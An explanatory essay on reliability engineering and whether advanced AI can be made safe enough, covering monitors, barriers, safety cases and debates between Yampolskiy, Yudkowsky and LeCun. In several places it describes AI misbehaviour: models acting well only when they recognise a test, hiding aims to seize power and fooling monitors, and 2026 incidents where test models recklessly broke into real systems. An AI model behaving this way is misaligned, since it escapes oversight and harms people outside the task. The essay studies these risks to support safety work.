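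Caution also carries risk. If a security company holds back an update for a day, most customers go without its protection that day.

### A checker that can overrule the controller

When a controller is too complex to verify, a simpler program may be able to check its plans. Salako and Muhammad assess such a monitor for driverless cars. It checks plans from machine-learning software, and if it rejects one, the car can switch to a fallback that carries as little risk as possible.

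If the controller proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000, a dangerous proposal gets through once in ten million hours. Testers could support the checker's figure with 95% confidence if the checker caught all of about 30,000 dangerous proposals. But if the controller goes wrong mainly in fog, where the checker also performs badly, tests in clear weather will make the pair look much safer than it is.

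The checker in Salako and Muhammad's example uses information about the objects the car is tracking. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, both the controller and the checker may treat the road as empty. CrowdStrike's checker had a similar gap because it did not test whether a file used more values than the program supplied.

It can also be hard to tell whether a checker was right to intervene. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, and the answer then depends on the simulation.

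### Backups and reserves

Backups limit the damage from a failure by making more of it reversible. If a hospital copies its records every hour instead of every day, a database failure destroys at most an hour of new records instead of a day's, even though the database fails just as often.

The Chicago hospital that lost its pharmacy database could rebuild it from paper printouts, which the computer could not alter. A second database that copied every change immediately might have copied the loss too. Staff also need to practise restoring the data and keep old copies long enough for somebody to notice gradual corruption.

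Reserves of fuel, money or spare equipment limit the harm until people can repair the system, but only if they are available in time. The Airbus A340 that made an emergency landing in Amsterdam had fuel in its other tanks, but that fuel was not available in time.

Financial reserves can't cover an unlimited loss, but a contract can sometimes limit the loss. Suppose a trading program might mistakenly sell up to a million borrowed shares at $10 each. If the firm has already bought the right to purchase a million shares at $15 each, it can lose at most $5 million plus the price of that right. This maximum holds only if a control that the program cannot override stops it from selling more than a million shares, and if the other party to the contract can deliver the shares.

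### Deciding not to deploy

Sometimes nobody can show that a system is reliable enough, and no safeguard limits the damage sufficiently. Littlewood and Strigini describe three remaining choices. People can use the system with limited confidence that it meets its safety requirement, decide not to use it, or set a weaker requirement, at least for the system's early life. Littlewood and Strigini regard the last choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and they prefer making it openly to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

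A weaker requirement can be reasonable at first because few copies are in use. If ten aircraft of a new type each fly 1,500 hours in their first six months, a limit of one catastrophe in ten million hours means a 0.15% chance of a catastrophe in that period. Over the 90 million hours flown by the fleet in the earlier example, the same limit would allow nine catastrophes.

British nuclear regulation has a public rule for deciding which risks to accept. Littlewood and colleagues explain that above a certain level, the authorities will not accept a risk except in extraordinary circumstances. Below that level, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule is hard to apply to software because engineers rarely know how much an extra review or test reduces the risk. But regulators can still refuse to let a system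 operate. According to Hansard, the inspectors would not let Sizewell B's computer-based protection system operate until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

The FDA sought to restrict use of the Therac-25 rather than ban it. In February 1987 it asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine until AECL had corrected it. Doctors could still use it with extreme caution if a patient's need outweighed the risk. The recommendation lasted until August. Leveson and Turner point out that science and engineering alone cannot determine when to ban a device that also saves lives.

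A limited trial makes sense only if the damage from one failure is limited. Flying ten aircraft instead of a thousand puts far fewer people at risk. But if a system's first failure could kill everyone, running even one copy puts everyone at risk, including people who were never asked and would gain nothing from it.

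## Does the argument show that advanced AI cannot be made safe enough?

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms every person at every kind of task. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can make such a system safe enough to build. His argument, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, has four premises:

1. All complex software contains faults.
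2. A failure of a superintelligent system could harm everyone.
3. Nobody would get a second chance after such a failure.
4. The system would keep learning, changing its own code and meeting new situations and hostile people, so evidence that it was safe one year would not show that it was safe the next.

Yampolskiy concludes that developers would have to write the most complex software ever with "zero bugs" on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He calls this a "perpetual safety machine" and thinks it is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

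Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach a similar conclusion without assuming that all software has faults. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, so the methods must work the first time anyone builds AI strong enough to do so.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that developers may be unable to correct such a system after switching it on. His example is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not fix the mistake.

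### The case for gradual engineering

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2018 Turing Award, rejects this picture. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compares it to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight and hoping it doesn't blow up. Engineers made airliners very safe through decades of fine tuning, and he expects AI to improve the same way. He also proposes building rules into AI so that it cannot produce outputs that break them. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error behind aviation's safety record.

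LeCun still holds this view, according to the title of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports from Seoul that he considers developing AI under proper safety standards safer than building jets. He added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and take over.

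The demand for "zero bugs" is weak because a system can be safe enough without being perfect. Someone in 1920 could have correctly said that no aircraft engine would ever be perfect, but that would not have shown that flying could never be safe enough. The comparison holds for AI, though, only if people survive its failures and can learn from them, as they did with air crashes.

AI companies say they can learn from releasing weaker systems before they release stronger ones. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it wanted to use what it learned this way to avoid having only one chance to get things right.

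Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. They also want society to become more resilient, better able to withstand AI failures and recover from them. Limited permissions, circuit breakers and stronger defences around likely targets help regardless of which model fails.

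*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports part of this optimism, arguing that customers will pay for safety as AI takes on more critical work. But it warns that AI may advance faster than markets and institutions can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for failures that spread slowly enough for people to respond.

### Must every fault be catastrophic?

A system can be safe without being free of bugs. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of past AI failures includes a program losing a game of Go and an email assistant suggesting inappropriate replies. Developers can prevent a catastrophe without eliminating faults like these, as long as the system has no fault that could cause a catastrophe or has safeguards that would stop such a fault from causing one.

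Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that more effort might make a system 99.9% safe but never 100%, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still go wrong eventually. The table shows how low the risk of catastrophe per decision would have to be to keep the total risk over a century to 1%, assuming each decision carries the same risk, independent of the others.

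| How often the system makes a decision that could be catastrophic | Decisions in 100 years | Highest acceptable chance per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A billion times a second | 3.2 billion billion | 1 in 320 billion billion |
| Once a second | 3.2 billion | 1 in 320 billion |
| Once a minute | 53 million | 1 in 5.3 billion |
| Once a day | 37,000 | 1 in 3.7 million |

Most decisions inside a computer affect nothing outside it. If a simple gate lets through only one important action a day, the target becomes about 90 trillion times easier than in the first row. But the gate must work, and it must detect an action that could set off many others, such as releasing a program that copies itself.

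The risks from each decision are also unlikely to be independent, because the number of decisions matters only if the system has a fault that could cause a catastrophe.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter system will do. A person who could always predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart. But safety doesn't require predicting every decision. Nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than any human, yet a short piece of code can stop it from making an illegal one. A rule against harming people is far harder to write than the rules of chess, and that difficulty is a better reason than unpredictability to doubt that advanced AI can be made safe enough.

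Yampolskiy concludes that 100% safe AI is impossible but that "we can still strive for Safer AI". He similarly argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot fully control advanced AI. These conclusions would show that AI cannot be made safe enough only if any chance of failure were too high, which would require something like an infinite expected loss.

The lack of perfect safety also does not make disaster likely. Fridman introduces Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance that AI will eventually destroy civilisation at 99.99% or more. A constant yearly risk would have to be about 9% to reach 99.99% within a century. Yampolskiy needs separate evidence for a risk that high, because the existence of bugs shows only that the risk may be above zero.

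### Does damage grow with capability?

Yampolskiy argues that the severity of AI accidents has always been in proportion to what the system could do. A noughts-and-crosses program can do no worse than lose a game. By this reasoning, a system able to affect all of humanity could harm all of humanity.

The damage a system can do depends not only on its capability but also on what it can reach, how many copies are running and how quickly people can stop it. CrowdStrike's faulty data file had no intelligence, but it crashed millions of computers because they all received it at once. Greater capability makes each of these factors harder to control, since a capable system may find ways to gain access that nobody gave it. The second premise is therefore plausible for a superintelligence with wide access to the world, but much weaker for one confined to a narrow job.

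If damage grows steadily with capability, small disasters should come before large ones and give people a chance to learn. Yampolskiy replies that a model might become dangerously capable partway through training, before anyone tests it. He also argues that small accidents work like vaccines against concern about AI. If an accident killed 12 people, he expects others would point out that smoking kills more and carry on. This second reply is a reasonable worry about how people will behave, but it doesn't show that they couldn't learn.

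### One attempt or many?

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post quote several researchers who expect to learn a lot before the stakes become so high. Paul Christiano expects useful feedback from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to respond. Joe Carlsmith notes that people can still learn from failures that don't threaten humanity's existence.

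Yudkowsky accepts that theory alone could not be enough and that earlier experiments teach something, but he doubts that they teach enough. NASA had learned from many earlier probes, yet it lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up over the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions. Similarly, whether somebody repays a ten-dollar loan shows little about whether they would steal a billion dollars.

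The dispute is therefore about how much evidence carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. The same difficulty arose with the driverless car that moved from winter to summer. If an assessor is 90% confident that a new AI model is no more dangerous than the old one, even a perfect record from the old one leaves up to 10% doubt about the new one, which only evidence about the new model can reduce. That doubt is not a 10% chance of disaster, because a more dangerous model might still cause no harm, or safeguards might stop it.

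People can also try again after some kinds of failure. One commenter distinguishes a model that exploits loopholes in how its trainers score it from a model that hides its aims to seize power. Developers can notice and correct the first problem, but the second might prevent any correction. The danger therefore depends more on how likely each problem is than on whether the software has bugs.

Surviving the first dangerous system would not end the risk either, because people would build and update others. Suppose a developer updates a system every month for a century, and each update has an independent chance of introducing a catastrophic fault. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a chance of no more than about one in 120,000 per update. The fourth premise therefore makes the target much stricter, but does not reduce it to zero. The developer could also lower the total risk by updating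 the system less often.

### Why AI models are harder to assure than ordinary code

The first premise is more convincing for an AI model than for a small program. Engineers can specify in a few lines what a sorting program should do, but nobody has written a complete specification of how to be helpful without causing harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, by Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), argues that a reliability claim needs a clear definition of failure, a stated range of conditions and evidence. Engineers do not yet agree even on what counts as a failure for AI. The paper counts a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and stopping to ask a person for help as a success.

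Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well on its training data, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They then test it to find out what it can do. Yampolskiy compares this process to watering a plant. A reviewer cannot read those numbers like ordinary code, and retraining a model to correct one behaviour may change others.

The way people use a model changes too. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about a system is no longer valid once its developers change the model, the documents it consults or the tools it can use. Adding more copies may not help much, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

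An AI model, unlike ordinary software, might behave well just because it has recognised a test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, a 5% chance that it is dangerous and would show this in tests, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous but would behave well in every test. However many tests the model passes, the assessor's confidence that it is safe cannot rise above 90/95, or about 95%. Raising it further requires other evidence, such as evidence from studying the model's internal workings or watching how it behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test.

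### Measurements and incidents in 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably AI agents carry out tasks using software tools. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some tools fail.

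The models became much more accurate over those two years but only slightly more reliable. They often solved a task on one run and failed it on another, and many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent runs will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer models broke safety rules less often, and serious violations were rare. The researchers left safety out of their overall score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their tests were too small to measure very rare events. Running the 26 customer service tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if those runs were independent and contained no serious violation, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of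 serious violations was below about 2.3% per run.

Real incidents also provide evidence. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

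In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for rogue agents. A leaky sandbox explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they continued once they had. Pan and colleagues find several failures in such cases: a route out of the test environment, an agent that did not stop when it should have, unauthorised effects on real systems and weak oversight.

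The incidents give both sides some support. People discovered the failures, investigated them and could change their procedures, as LeCun would expect. But testers had relied on a barrier that did not exist, and the models' own judgement did not make up for its absence. The models also had powerful abilities and internet access before anyone had shown that they would use them reliably, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be cautious.

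### Can anyone guarantee that AI is safe?

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that harm is impossible or only that its probability is below some limit.

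For example, suppose an AI system controls the temperature of a chemical reactor. The world model would describe how the reactor heats and cools, and the specification would set a maximum temperature. The verifier would have to prove that no command the AI can give would take the reactor above that temperature. All three parts are much harder for a general-purpose assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. A guarantee for a narrow job can be useful with a specification far below level 7.

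Yampolskiy admires the proposal but said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it cannot permanently solve the problem. He argues that the verifier is also software that somebody must verify, and that verifying a new AI system would take a system of equal or greater complexity that people already know to be safe. The second claim is too strong, because checking a proof does not take great intelligence, even though finding it may. AI wrote the 180 million lines of proof about open-source libraries described earlier, and a far simpler program checked them. That program may have faults, but people can examine it and compare it with other checkers.

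He also doubts that anyone can verify a system that rewrites its own code, since it could store parts of itself elsewhere. Developers could accept a change only with a new proof and restrict where the system can store information. The system would then be somewhat less capable, because it could not modify itself freely.

Yampolskiy's strongest objection is that we don't know how to prove things about people and the physical world. Yudkowsky writes that mathematics cannot, even in principle, prove an AI safe. Both are right that a proof cannot establish that the model of the world it relies on is accurate. Most of the remaining risk may come from a mistake in the assumptions, as with the safety arguments for particle colliders, but engineers can at least use the proof to identify which assumptions to test.

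### Safety cases and simpler guards

When developers cannot fully prove that a system is safe, they can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model would not cause one even if it could. For AI more capable than people, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

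OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It adopted safety cases in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and reviews each model before staff use it and again before release. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a harmful program doubled every ten minutes, it would grow by only about 4% in that time. But somebody must first notice the problem, and halting the original model would not stop copies running elsewhere.

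A safety case lets outsiders see and attack the reasoning behind a safety claim, but it does not make a system safe, and a developer that writes its own has an interest in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method records the doubts in such arguments. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends, and that this is not feasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can assure by ordinary methods.

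However, a guard may need AI too. A driverless car's guard has to recognise pedestrians, and a guard for an AI agent may have to determine whether a long computer program is harmful. A guard that blocks all network traffic doesn't need AI, but it makes the agent much less useful.

### Setting a limit and showing that AI meets it

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare two kinds of limit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but basing decisions mostly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

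The first atomic bomb provides a precedent for a numerical limit. According to the writer Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the work if calculations had put the chance of destroying the Earth above about three in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that risk would mean 24,000 expected deaths. In 2025, Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed that AI companies similarly calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, which they called the "Compton constant".

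Suppose regulators limit the chance of a disaster to one in a million per year. A record without disasters could not show that a system meets this limit, because 95% confidence would require 3 million years of operation. As Parnas argued about missile defence, a system might work without anyone being able to show it beforehand. The evidence would have to come from separate parts of the system.

For example, a developer might argue that the model has at most a one in 100 chance each year of attempting something catastrophic, that a monitor misses at most one such attempt in 100, and that the barrier around the model has at most a one in 100 chance of containing a fault. If these are independent, the chance of all three happening in a given year is at most one in a million.

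The monitor and the barrier may not fail independently, because a model clever enough to deceive the monitor may also be better at finding a way through the barrier. Littlewood and Rushby's rule for a complex system beside a simple one helps because it uses the chance that the barrier has a fault, which doesn't depend on how clever the model is. The developer can multiply that chance by the chance that an attempt gets past the monitor, but must still add a term for common causes, such as a configuration mistake that disables both. If such a mistake happens once in 1,000 years and the model would exploit it, the overall risk cannot be below one in 1,000 a year.

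Each of these figures needs different evidence. Experts can try to get harmful actions past the monitor, and if it catches all 300 independent attempts, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about one in 100 attempts of that kind. Engineers can keep the barrier simple, prove properties of its software and invite attackers to break it. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers can train it to perform the task and see whether it still fails. Outsiders should check the results, and developers should record near misses, since the attempts that the monitor stops are evidence of how often the model makes them.

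These methods work best while people can attack at least as well as the AI. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that a human can imitate an AI in a test only up to human ability, and they doubt that anyone can run such tests beyond that level. Weaker AI systems could serve as attackers, but they too might miss something that a superintelligence would find. If the AI were superintelligent, 300 failed attacks by people would be little evidence that the monitor could stop it. The developer would then need a barrier that did not depend on outwitting the AI, or would have to leave the system unbuilt until there was better evidence.
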